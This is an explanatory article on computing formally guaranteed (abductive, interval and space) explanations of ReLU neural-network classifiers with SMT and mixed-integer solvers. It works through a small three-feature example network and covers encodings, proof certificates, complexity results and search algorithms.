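# Formally guaranteed explanations of classifiers in linear real arithmetic

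## What is a formally guaranteed explanation of a classifier?

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one class from a fixed, finite list. For example, one classifier takes thirteen medical indicators of a patient and returns "high risk" or "low risk" of a heart attack. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute the class through layers of weighted sums. A person who reads the weights of a trained network usually cannot tell why it assigned a patient to a particular class. The field of explainable AI tries to explain such decisions, and most of its methods estimate which parts of the input mattered. A formally guaranteed explanation is stricter. It consists of a condition on the input and a proof that every allowed input meeting the condition gets the same class.

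*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A patient sneezes, has a headache, weighs 70 kg and is 40 years old, and a network predicts flu. A possible explanation is "sneezes and has a headache". It is correct if the network predicts flu for every patient with those two symptoms, whatever their weight and age. The explanation describes the network's behaviour, so it can be correct even if the network is wrong about medicine.

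### The classifier, its domain and a sample point

The inputs to a classifier are its features, x1 to xm, and each feature has a set of possible values. These sets make up the domain. For a continuous feature, the set is an interval with finite ends, such as 0.5 to 2.1 metres for a person's height. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2026) justifies the finite ends on the grounds that a network's training data covers a finite range of values, and the network behaves unpredictably far outside that range. The sample point is the input whose prediction someone wants explained, and its class is what the classifier returns for it.

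Their survey also supplies a network small enough to work through by hand. Its three features x1, x2 and x3 each lie between 0 and 4, and it computes

```
a1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x3)
a2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)
o1 = a1 − 4·a2
o2 = −a1 + 4·a2
```

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its argument if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network predicts class 1 if o1 ≥ o2 and class 2 otherwise. The sample point is (1, 1, 3), where a1 = 2 + 3 = 5. The sum inside a2 is −1 + 1 − 3 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The outputs are 5 and −5, so the class is 1. At (0, 4, 0), a1 is 0 and a2 is 4, so the outputs are −16 and 16 and the class is 2.

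Testing nearby points could suggest which properties of (1, 1, 3) force the network to output class 1, but a proof requires a language that can express both the network and the candidate reason.

### Linear real arithmetic and the SMT solver

That language is linear real arithmetic. Its basic statements compare a weighted sum of real variables with a constant, as in 2.5·x1 + 3.1·x2 ≥ 6. Larger formulas combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not". SMT-LIB is a standard input format for solvers, and its catalogue, *Logics*, lists the language as QF_LRA. QF stands for quantifier-free, so formulas can't contain "for every x" or "there is an x". L stands for linear, which rules out multiplying one variable by another, and RA stands for real arithmetic.

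An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) is a program that decides whether some assignment of numbers to the variables makes a formula true. Take these three lines, all of which must hold together:

```
x + y ≤ 4
x ≥ 1
y ≥ 3  or  y ≥ x + 1
```

They are satisfiable, and a solver can output numbers that show it, for example x = 1 and y = 2. Now raise one constant:

```
x + y ≤ 4
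x ≥ 2
y ≥ 3  or  y ≥ x + 1
```

These lines are unsatisfiable. If y ≥ 3, then x + y is at least 5. If instead y ≥ x + 1, then y is also at least 3, so the sum is still at least 5. Both alternatives contradict the first line. These two additions prove the result for every pair of numbers, which testing pairs one by one could not do because there are infinitely many.

Restricting formulas to linear ones makes solving them more reliable. According to Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, a page in the guide to its solver Z3, the solver handles linear real formulas with the dual simplex method, a standard technique of linear optimisation, but may return "unknown" or run forever on formulas that multiply variables together. Z3's reals are mathematical reals, not the floating-point numbers of ordinary programs, according to the same guide. ReLU is not a linear function, but it consists of two linear pieces,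 so a linear formula can express it by joining them with an "or".

### Checking an explanation with one query

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition in its most general form. An explanation of class c is a formula φ over the features such that the classifier assigns c to every x in the domain that satisfies φ. The paper calls such a formula a space explanation, and the set of allowed inputs that satisfy it the impact space. The definition does not refer to a sample point, but in practice one starts from a sample and looks for a φ that covers it.

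The words "for every x" seem to put the definition out of reach of a language without quantifiers. The way round is to look for an exception. A set of premises entails a conclusion exactly when the premises together with the negated conclusion are unsatisfiable, so a solver can settle a claim about all inputs by searching for a single bad one. To check whether x1 + x3 ≥ 4 explains class 1 in the example network, one gives the solver four things at once:

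```
explanation:   x1 + x3 ≥ 4
domain:        0 ≤ x1 ≤ 4,  0 ≤ x2 ≤ 4,  0 ≤ x3 ≤ 4
network:       the four equations for a1, a2, o1 and o2
not class 1:   o2 > o1
```

With more than two classes, the last line becomes an "or": some other output exceeds the output for c.

If the solver finds that the four parts are jointly unsatisfiable, no allowed input that meets the condition gets a different class, so the explanation is proved. If it finds that they are satisfiable, the values it outputs for x1, x2 and x3 are a counterexample, an allowed input that meets the condition but gets a different class. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it.

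This query is unsatisfiable. The sum inside a2 is x2 − (x1 + x3). In the domain, x2 is at most 4, and the condition requires x1 + x3 to be at least 4, so the sum is at most 0 and a2 = 0. Then o1 = a1 and o2 = −a1. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so o1 is at least as large as o2, which contradicts the last line of the query.

Whether the formula is an explanation depends on the domain. If x2 could go up to 10 instead of 4, the formula would no longer be an explanation, because at (0, 10, 4) the network computes a1 = 4 and a2 = 6 and predicts class 2.

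Suppose someone proposes x3 ≥ 3 alone as the reason for the prediction, because the sample has a large x3. The query is now satisfiable, with (0, 4, 3) as a witness. At that point, a1 is 3, a2 is 1, the outputs are −1 and 1, and the class is 2. This counterexample rules out the proposed reason but doesn't affect the prediction at (1, 1, 3).

What an explanation guarantees also depends on how ties are treated. Gomes and colleagues count an input as class c only if the output for c is strictly the largest. Under that convention, the point (0, 0, 0), where both outputs of the example network are 0, would be a counterexample to any explanation of class 1 that covered it, whereas it would not be one under the rule that gives ties to class 1.

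Without its first line, the query is satisfiable whenever the network assigns some allowed input to another class. If the first line is the full sample point, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 and x3 = 3, the query is unsatisfiable because the network gives that input only one class. The sample point is therefore already a correct but useless explanation of its own classification. Explaining the prediction means weakening those three equations as far as possible while keeping the query unsatisfiable.

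The formula x1 ≥ 5 also passes the test, but only because no allowed input satisfies it, so there can be no exceptions. A sensible definition has to exclude such empty conditions by requiring φ either to be consistent with the domain or to hold at the sample point.

The test also works with solvers other than SMT solvers. One is a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Another is a neural network verifier, which specialises in proving that a network's outputs meet a condition on a given set of inputs.

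### How general an explanation can be

Kolárik and colleagues order the main kinds of explanation by how much freedom the formula has. An abductive explanation fixes some features at their sample values and lets the others vary, as in x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 with any value of x2. An interval explanation gives each chosen feature a range, such as x1 between 1 and 4 and x3 between 3 and 4. A space explanation can be any formula, so it can also relate features to one another, as x1 + x3 ≥ 4 does. Abductive and interval explanations are special cases of space explanations.

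In the example, the domain is a cube of volume 64. The impact space of the abductive explanation is a line segment, which has no volume. The impact space of the interval explanation is a box of volume 12, a little under a fifth of the cube. The inequality x1 + x3 ≥ 4 holds on a prism of volume 32, half the cube. The prism contains the box, which contains the segment.

On this domain 2·x1 + x3 is never negative, so a1 equals it, and class 2 requires 2·x1 + x3 < 4·(x2 − x1 − x3). The network therefore predicts class 1 exactly when 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 4·x2, which is true on about 91% of the cube. This inequality is the most general explanation of class 1. It fits on one line for this network, which has two hidden units, but for a network of practical size the exact condition would usually be far too long to read, so people settle for narrower explanations.

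An abductive explanation is minimal if dropping any of its features would break the guarantee. Fixing x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 is minimal, because fixing only x1 = 1 allows the input (1, 4, 0), which gets class 2, and fixing only x3 = 3 allows (0, 4, 3), which also gets class 2. Other pairs are minimal too. Fixing x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 forces class 1, because the sum inside a2 is then −x3 and cannot be positive, and fixing x2 = 1 and x3 = 3 works in the same way.

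A richer language for conditions always allows explanations at least as general as a poorer one does, but two particular explanations may overlap without either containing the other. For example, the explanation "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" covers the point (1, 1, 0), which x1 + x3 ≥ 4 leaves out, even though the first has zero volume and the second covers half the cube.

Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, instead score each feature's influence on the prediction, estimating the scores from the model's outputs on sampled or altered inputs. These scores lack the kind of guarantee described above because, as Labbaf and colleagues point out, the model's behaviour outside the samples remains unknown.

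### Where the method comes from

These explanations rely on abduction, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced. Abduction goes backwards from a conclusion to a hypothesis that would yield it, whereas deduction goes from premises to what follows from them. In *Explain*, Dillig and Dillig (2013) require that the hypothesis entail the conclusion when combined with the known premises, and that it not contradict those premises. The second condition rules out x1 ≥ 5 in the example above. In their own example, the goal is to show that 2x − y + 3z ≤ 10, given only that x ≤ 0 and y > 1, and their tool returns the hypothesis z ≤ 4. They work over the integers, where y > 1 means y ≥ 2. Over the reals, z ≤ 4 would be too weak, since x = 0, y = 1.5 and z = 4 give 10.5, and the bound would have to be z ≤ 11/3.

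Researchers in program verification put abduction to practical use. When a verification tool cannot prove that a program is safe, either the program has a bug or the tool has raised a false alarm, and a programmer must find out which. Dillig, Dillig and Aiken, in *Automated Error Diagnosis Using Abductive Inference* (2012), used abduction to compute the smallest missing fact that would distinguish the two cases, then asked the programmer whether it was true. In their user study, the share of reports that programmers classified correctly rose from 33% to 90%, and the time per report fell from about five minutes to under one.

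*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018), presented at the AAAI conference in 2019, applied the idea to classifiers. The network and its domain serve as the premises, the predicted class as the conclusion, and the explanation as the hypothesis. In program verification the hypothesis is a guess that someone still has to confirm, whereas the feature values in an explanation are already true of the sample point, so only the entailment needs proof.

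Shih, Choi and Darwiche had taken a first step earlier in 2018 by compiling Bayesian network classifiers into decision diagrams. Their technique is specific to that type of model, and the compiled diagram can be exponentially large. Ignatiev and colleagues required only that the model could be written as constraints and that a solver could answer entailment queries about them. However, they restricted the hypotheses to subsets of the sample's own feature values, which is how "abductive explanation" came to mean a set of fixed features. Labbaf and colleagues object that this misuses the word "abductive", because abduction as logicians define it places no such limit on the hypothesis. Their space explanations remove the limit.

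## How can linear arithmetic describe a neural network that is not linear?

ReLU is the only part of the example network that is not linear. A unit is active when the weighted sum entering it is positive, and inactive otherwise. If the state of every unit in a network is fixed, each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. A weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so each output of the network is a linear function of the inputs, plus a constant. The inputs that put the units into those states satisfy one linear inequality per unit, and these inequalities define a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n combinations of states, so finitely many polyhedra cover the domain, and the network is linear on each.

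The example network has only two such pieces. Its first unit receives 2·x1 + x3, which is never negative when the features lie between 0 and 4. Its second unit receives x2 − x1 − x3, so it changes state on the plane x2 = x1 + x3. The second unit is active in the corner that this plane cuts off the cube, which is a sixth of the cube's volume.

Other small networks have far more pieces. For an input x between 0 and 1, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks and four linear pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Twenty copies contain 40 ReLUs and produce 1,048,576 pieces. Listing the pieces is impractical even for a network this small, but a short formula can still describe the function exactly.

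### Writing the network as a formula

The formula stays short because it leaves the state of each unit open. It gives every hidden unit two variables, z for the sum that enters and a for the output:

```
z1 = 2·x1 + x3
z2 = −x1 + x2 − x3
a1 = if z1 > 0 then z1 else 0
a2 = if z2 > 0 then z2 else 0
o1 = a1 − 4·a2
o2 = −a1 + 4·a2
```

The "if" is part of the SMT-LIB language and abbreviates an "or". The third line, for example, means "z1 > 0 and a1 = z1, or z1 ≤ 0 and a1 = 0". A deeper network repeats the pattern, and the outputs of one layer enter the sums of the next. Each unit adds one equation and one "if", so the length of the formula grows with the number of weights, not the number of pieces. A computer stores each weight as a binary fraction, so the formula can include its exact value.

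The last part of the query, "not class c", needs one alternative for each rival class, such as o2 > oc. For GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign images with 43 classes, this means 42 alternatives joined by "or". Another option is to run 42 separate queries, in which case the explanation holds if all of them are unsatisfiable. Whether an alternative uses > or ≥ depends on how ties are broken. In the example network, a tie goes to class 1, so the query to explain class 2 must use o1 ≥ o2.

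Most classifiers end with a softmax step, which turns the outputs into probabilities. It replaces each output oi with e^oi divided by the sum of all these exponentials. The exponential function isn't linear, but as Kolárik and colleagues note in their survey, the encoding can leave this step out. A larger output always has a larger exponential, and all the exponentials are divided by the same positive sum, so the class with the largest output also has the largest probability.

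This works only for questions about which class scores highest. A guarantee that class 1 gets a probability of at least 90% depends on the output values as well as their order. With two classes, the condition is o1 − o2 ≥ ln 9, about 2.2. This is linear, but ln 9 is irrational, so the formula must use a slightly larger rational number. With three or more classes, the condition contains a sum of exponentials, which no linear formula can express exactly.

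### The exact rule for the example network

The rule stated earlier, that the example network predicts class 1 exactly when 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 4·x2, follows from two cases. If x2 ≤ x1 + x3, the second unit is inactive. The outputs are then 2·x1 + x3 and its negative, and since 2·x1 + x3 is never negative here, class 1 always wins. If x2 > x1 + x3, the second unit is active and

```
o1 = (2·x1 + x3) − 4·(x2 − x1 − x3) = 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3
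```

The other output is again the negative of this one, so class 1 wins exactly when 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 0.

The full rule is therefore "x2 ≤ x1 + x3, or 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 0". Its first half turns out to be superfluous, which a rearrangement makes visible:

```
6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 = (2·x1 + x3) + 4·(x1 + x3 − x2)
```

When x2 ≤ x1 + x3, the second bracket is at least zero, and so is the first, because of the bounds on the domain. Every input in the first case therefore satisfies the inequality from the second case, so that inequality alone describes class 1 on the whole cube.

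The merger depends on the features being nonnegative. At the point (−2, 0, 2), both units would be inactive and both outputs would be 0, so the network would predict class 1, but the left side of the inequality would be −2. In a network of practical size, the exact rule is an "or" over a vast number of polyhedra, and there is no reason to expect it to simplify to something short. A solver therefore has to work from the layer-by-layer formula.

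### A switch variable for each ReLU

Mixed-integer linear programming describes the same network without an "if". It gives each ReLU an extra variable that can only be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, set out the translation, which for the second unit of the example gives

```
a2 − s2 = −x1 + x2 − x3
a2 ≥ 0,   s2 ≥ 0
a2 ≤ 4·(1 − d2)
s2 ≤ 8·d2
d2 = 0  or  d2 = 1
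```

If d2 = 0, then s2 must be 0 and a2 equals the incoming sum, so the unit is active. If d2 = 1, then a2 must be 0 and s2 equals the absolute value of the negative sum.

The constants 4 and 8 come from the domain, where the incoming sum lies between −8 and 4. Smaller constants would exclude inputs that the domain allows. Sälzer and Lange point out that suitable constants are certain to exist only if every input is bounded. The "if" encoding doesn't need them.

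The constants also affect speed. A mixed-integer solver usually begins by letting d2 take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem purely linear. This relaxed problem is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the network and possibly others. For instance, when the incoming sum is 0, the real unit outputs 0, but the relaxed constraints allow a2 to be as high as 8/3. With 100 in place of both 4 and 8, a2 could be as high as 50. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the exact one, and the query is settled. Otherwise the solver has to try d2 = 0 and d2 = 1 separately, which happens less often when the constants are tight.

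### How the solver searches

An SMT solver combines a propositional search with an arithmetic procedure. The search treats each inequality in the formula as a variable that is true or false, and chooses truth values that fit the "and", "or" and "not". Because these variables include inequalities such as z2 > 0, the chosen values also determine whether each ReLU outputs its input or zero. The arithmetic procedure, the simplex method, then tests whether any real numbers satisfy all the chosen inequalities.

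*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of simplex that such solvers use. The algorithm gives every variable a trial value so that all the equations hold, but some values may be out of bounds. It picks a variable that is out of bounds and tries to bring it within them by changing other variables in its equation, as far as their own bounds allow. If every variable ends up within its bounds, the trial values are a solution. If a variable is out of bounds and the bounds on the others in its equation prevent any change that would bring it closer, the system has no solution.

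Suppose the proposed explanation of class 1 is x1 + x3 ≥ 3.5, which is slightly weaker than x1 + x3 ≥ 4. The earlier proof no longer applies, because the second unit is active at some inputs that meet the new condition, such as (0, 4, 3.5). So the solver has to refute o2 > o1 for every combination of active and inactive units.

Suppose the first unit is inactive, so 2·x1 + x3 ≤ 0. Since x1 ≥ 0, it follows that x1 + x3 ≤ 0, which contradicts the explanation whether or not the second unit is active. Now suppose the first unit is active and the second is inactive. Then o1 = 2·x1 + x3 and o2 = −(2·x1 + x3), so o2 > o1 would require 2·x1 + x3 to be negative. This is impossible because the first unit is active only if 2·x1 + x3 is positive.

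If both units are active, o2 > o1 becomes 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 < 0. No single constraint rules this out, but a weighted sum of four of them does:

```
5 × ( −x1 − x3 ≤ −3.5 )             explanation
4 × ( x2 ≤ 4 )                      domain
1 × ( −x1 ≤ 0 )                     domain
1 × ( 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 < 0 )      not class 1
sum:  0 < −1.5
```

Every variable cancels on the left, and the right side is −17.5 + 16 = −1.5. An input satisfying all four lines would imply 0 < −1.5, so no such input exists.

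The multipliers 5, 4, 1 and 1 form a Farkas certificate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) defines a certificate for a system of inequalities A·v ≤ b as a list λ of non-negative numbers for which λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. Farkas' lemma guarantees that one exists whenever the system has no solution. If the system includes strict inequalities, a sum of 0 < 0 also counts. Lowering 3.5 to 3.2 gives that sum here. The explanation fails for any lower value; for example, the input (0, 4, 3.1) gets class 2.

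The solver gets the multipliers with almost no extra computation. Simplex changes its equations only by scaling and adding them, so the equation in which no variable can move is already a weighted sum of the original ones. A separate program can confirm the solver's answer by checking the certificate, which takes a few multiplications and additions.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) arranges the whole argument as a tree. Each fork splits on the state of one ReLU, and if every leaf holds a contradiction, the tree proves that the query is unsatisfiable. Two ReLUs have four combinations of states, but the proof above has only three leaves because the first contradiction did not involve the second ReLU. That contradiction shows that the first ReLU must be active. A solver can store such a result as a new clause so that it does not explore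 the same case again.

The solver can also avoid forks by first working out the range of each sum. In a toy network from Isac and colleagues, the first unit receives x1 − x2, with x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1. The sum is at least 1, so the unit is active for every allowed input and needs no fork.

The order in which a solver makes its choices also affects its speed. A general-purpose solver has no information about which variables represent the network's units or which layer comes first. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) modifies solvers to go through the units layer by layer and try each unit's state at the sample point first. The solver can still reverse any of these choices, so its answers remain correct. The guided runs were faster by orders of magnitude.

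### What a query can cost

None of these methods removes the worst case, in which n ReLUs produce 2^n linear systems. Katz and colleagues worked with 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so its worst case is about 2 × 10^90 linear systems. They reported that the "if" encoding comes close to this worst case in practice and is usable only for very small networks.

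The Reluplex solver builds ReLU into the simplex method. It lets a unit's input and output violate the ReLU relation temporarily, fixes the violations as it runs, and only occasionally splits a unit into its two linear cases. It was used to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than any that exact methods had handled before. The plain encoding is still slow. In the 2026 experiments by Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, with 50 units per layer and a limit of five minutes per explanation, the unguided solver never finished on networks trained on heart-attack data with more than four hidden layers.

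Katz and colleagues stated that the query is NP-complete, which is a theoretical reason to expect such trouble. NP-completeness means that a satisfying input, if there is one, is quick to check, and that a fast method for all such queries would yield a fast method for thousands of other problems that appear intractable. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or".

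The proof turns a 3-SAT problem into a network. Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable enters as 1 − x. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) computes the value of a clause, which is 0 if all three entries are 0 and 1 if at least one is 1. All the clauses hold exactly when their values add up to the number of clauses.

However, the inputs are real numbers, so they can all be set to 1/2, which makes every clause come out as 1 even when no assignment of true and false satisfies them all. The network therefore needs another part that forces each input to be 0 or 1. It can use the expression ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2), which equals 1/2 only at those two values. The original proof had a gap at this step. Katz and colleagues closed it in a later version, and Sälzer and Lange closed it independently.

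Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that satisfying inputs are quick to check. The original method was to guess an input and run the network on it, without showing that the guessed numbers could be short enough to write down. They instead guess the state of each ReLU, which leaves a linear program that known algorithms solve in polynomial time. Queries are therefore easy for networks with a fixed, small number of ReLUs, however many inputs they have, so the difficulty comes from choosing the states.

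Later results indicate that the problem is hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved that it stays hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Their proofs need many inputs, but Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) showed in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with a single input ever outputs anything but zero. In *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, Grohe (2026) adds that this question is hard even when the input is restricted to the interval from 0 to 1. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) suggests that the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights.

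An explanation is valid when the query for a counterexample is unsatisfiable. Proving this takes a tree that may have exponentially many leaves, whereas a single counterexample is a short proof that a query is satisfiable. Some valid explanations have no short proof of any kind, unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

Some researchers went beyond NP-hardness and tried to show how slow any method must be. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concluded that, as the number of inputs grows, simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method. That conclusion assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, so lower bounds that assumed it lost their support.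 The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the proof that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Methods better than enumeration may now be possible, but the refutation does not supply one, because translating a network into 3-SAT clauses can add many variables. The NP-hardness proofs do not depend on the hypothesis and still stand.

### What linear formulas cannot express

Linear arithmetic describes a ReLU network exactly, but it doesn't allow multiplying variables together, which limits what one can ask about the network. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2024) gives y = 3·x1 − 4·x2 + 7 as an example of an allowed formula and y = 5·x1·x2 − 3 as an example of a forbidden one.

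Linear formulas cannot express some natural explanations exactly. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, so "a body mass index of at least 30" means weight ≥ 30·height², and a linear formula can only approximate that curve with straight segments. Linear formulas can also only approximate "within a certain distance of the sample point" for Euclidean distance, which involves squares. They can express it exactly if distance is measured as the largest difference in any feature or as the sum of the absolute differences.

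The weights, too, have to be known numbers. Suppose someone asks whether an explanation would still hold if retraining changed each weight by up to 1%. The weights are then variables, and the network's sums contain products of variables. Fixing the input removes these products only from the first layer. At the sample point (1, 1, 3), that layer computes sums such as w1 + w2 + 3·w3, which are linear in the weights, but the second layer multiplies its own unknown weights by outputs that depend on the first layer's weights. Formulas with such products belong to non-linear real arithmetic. Algorithms for that theory exist, but Grohe and colleagues describe them as notoriously complex.

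Their paper also studies FO(SUM), a language that treats a network as a graph with numbers stored on its nodes and connections. Its formulas can multiply and add those numbers, so a single formula can evaluate every network of a given depth, whereas QF_LRA needs a new formula for each network. The weights are still known data, and "for every" in FO(SUM) ranges over the units of the network, not over all real inputs. Even so, Grohe and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, FO(SUM) can express every question about the network's function that linear arithmetic can, including questions with "for every x". It can also express the integral of that function over a box, which first-order logic over the reals cannot express even with products allowed.

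## How does a solver find the features that suffice for a prediction?

Fixing every feature at its value in the sample point guarantees the class predicted for that point, so a search for an abductive explanation can start from the full point and discard whatever the proof does not need. Deleting a feature's equation from the query lets that feature take any value in its domain.

### The deletion algorithm

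The standard method visits each feature once, in any order:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the sample point.
2. Free the next feature.
3. Run the query: does any allowed input satisfy the remaining equations and get a different class?
4. If not, leave the feature free. If so, fix it again.
5. Return to step 2 until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

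For the example network at (1, 1, 3), the procedure visits x1, x2 and x3 in that order. With x1 free, the query is unsatisfiable, so x1 stays free. With x2 free as well, the solver returns the earlier counterexample (0, 4, 3), which gets class 2, so x2 goes back to 1. With x1 and x3 free, the solver returns (0, 1, 0), where o1 is −4, so x3 goes back to 3. The explanation is x2 = 1 and x3 = 3.

The result is sufficient because the fixed features force the class at every stage. They do so at the start, when all features are fixed, and the algorithm permanently frees a feature only after the solver proves that the remaining fixed features suffice.

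The result is also minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it. If the algorithm kept feature i, then when it tested i it found a counterexample that agreed with the sample on all the other features fixed at that time. Later steps only freed more features, so this counterexample still agrees with the sample on every feature in the final explanation except i. Without i, the explanation would therefore allow the counterexample. This is true of every feature in the explanation, so one pass is enough.

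*VeriX* (2022), which applies the algorithm to image classifiers, notes that sufficiency requires only a sound solver, one that reports a proof only when the claim is true. Minimality also requires the solver to be complete, so that it finds a proof whenever the claim is true. If the solver gives up on a query, the algorithm has to keep the feature fixed, and the explanation is still correct but may contain unnecessary features.

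### The margin as a budget

For this network, a short calculation can replace the solver. The network predicts class 1 exactly when 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 0, and at (1, 1, 3) the left side is 6 − 4 + 15 = 17. This margin is a budget. Freeing a feature uses up as much of it as the feature's worst value can take away:

| Freed feature | Sample value | Worst value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
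| x2 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| x3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |

Each feature has its own term in the sum, so the losses add up. Any single loss is at most 17, but the smallest loss for a pair, x1 and x2, is 18. The solver can therefore free any one feature but not two, which leaves three minimal explanations, each with two features. The deletion algorithm frees the first feature it visits and keeps the other two, so the order in which it visits them determines which explanation it returns.

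Features that pass separate tests can't always be freed together. With the same numbers, all three features pass, but freeing them all would leave nothing fixed. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that separate tests can safely identify only features to keep. If freeing one feature while all the others are fixed produces a counterexample, that feature belongs to every explanation. A program can run these tests in parallel and keep all the features that fail.

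### Counting the queries

Deletion needs one query for each of the m features, but binary search can need fewer. It puts the features in order and finds the smallest t such that fixing the first t features suffices for the prediction, with the rest left free. A sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are fixed, so repeated halving finds t in about log₂ m queries. Feature t must stay fixed because the first t − 1 features don't suffice without it, and the features after it are freed permanently. The search then repeats on the first t − 1 features, with feature t fixed, and ends when the features it has kept suffice on their own.

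Each round finds one feature of the explanation, so an explanation of size k takes about k log m queries, as Kolárik and colleagues note. Images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each, so an explanation with 10 pixels would take about 100 queries instead of 784. Above roughly 80 pixels, the estimate exceeds 784 and the method no longer saves queries.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, a successor to VeriX. VeriX+ tries to free a whole block of features with one query, and halves the block if the query fails. For a given feature order, it returns the same explanation as deletion.

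*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports the same crossover in measured times, using the same verifier for both searches. On a network with 20 ReLUs, where explanations of MNIST images averaged 71 pixels, halving blocks instead of testing single features cut the average time from 183 to 65 seconds. On a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, where explanations had more than 450 pixels, halving blocks raised the time from 7,980 to 9,165 seconds. The paper's algorithm, FaVeX, starts with blocks and switches permanently to single features once a block has shrunk to one feature and the query still fails.

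### Contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation lists features whose values are enough to guarantee the prediction. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change could overturn it. For the budget at (1, 1, 3), this means a minimal set whose combined losses exceed 17. Any two features meet this condition but no single feature does, so the contrastive explanations are {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}.

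Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. Fixing a set of features fails to guarantee the class exactly when the free features include a whole contrastive explanation, since changing those features can alter the class. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, which makes it a hitting set. At (1, 1, 3), the contrastive explanations are the three pairs of features. The set {x1} misses {x2, x3}, but any two features hit all three pairs, which gives the three abductive explanations again.

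The relation also holds in the other direction. If a set of features has none in common with some abductive explanation, changing the values in the set leaves that explanation fixed, so the class cannot change. If the set shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation, the features outside it don't suffice for the prediction, so some change to the values in the set alters the class. The minimal sets of features that can change the class are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations, and vice versa.

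The two families happen to be identical at (1, 1, 3), but they differ at (3, 1, 1). The margin there is 18 − 4 + 5 = 19, and the losses for x1, x2 and x3 are 18, 12 and 5. Changing x2 and x3 together lowers the margin by only 17, so the contrastive explanations are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. The abductive explanations are the minimal sets that hit both, {x1} and {x2, x3}.

This duality can save queries. Kolárik and colleagues describe a method that first looks for single features and pairs of features whose change alters the class. Any such single feature goes straight into the explanation. Once the search has freed one feature of a pair, it must keep the other.

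### Minimal is not the same as smallest

At (3, 1, 1), the two abductive explanations, {x1} and {x2, x3}, are both minimal but differ in size. The deletion algorithm returns {x2, x3} if it visits x1 first and {x1} otherwise, so it is not guaranteed to find a smallest explanation, which is one with the fewest features.

The duality yields a method for finding a smallest explanation. The method keeps a list of known contrastive explanations, proposes a smallest set of features that hits them all, meaning it contains at least one feature from each, and runs the query on that set. Any counterexample yields a new contrastive explanation for the list, and the method proposes again. At (3, 1, 1), suppose the list contains only {x1, x2} and the proposal is {x2}. The query returns the counterexample (0, 1, 0), which adds {x1, x3} to the list. The smallest set that hits both is {x1}, and its query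 is unsatisfiable, so {x1} is an explanation. No smaller explanation can exist, because it would also have to hit everything on the list. However, the list can grow exponentially long.

The model determines how much harder it is to find a smallest explanation than a minimal one. Both are easy to find for a linear classifier whose features vary independently. A solver can sort the features by loss and free those with the smallest losses until freeing the next would push the total loss past the margin. At (3, 1, 1), this frees x3 and x2, with a total loss of 17, and keeps x1. No other choice can free more features, because any other set of the same size has at least as large a total loss.

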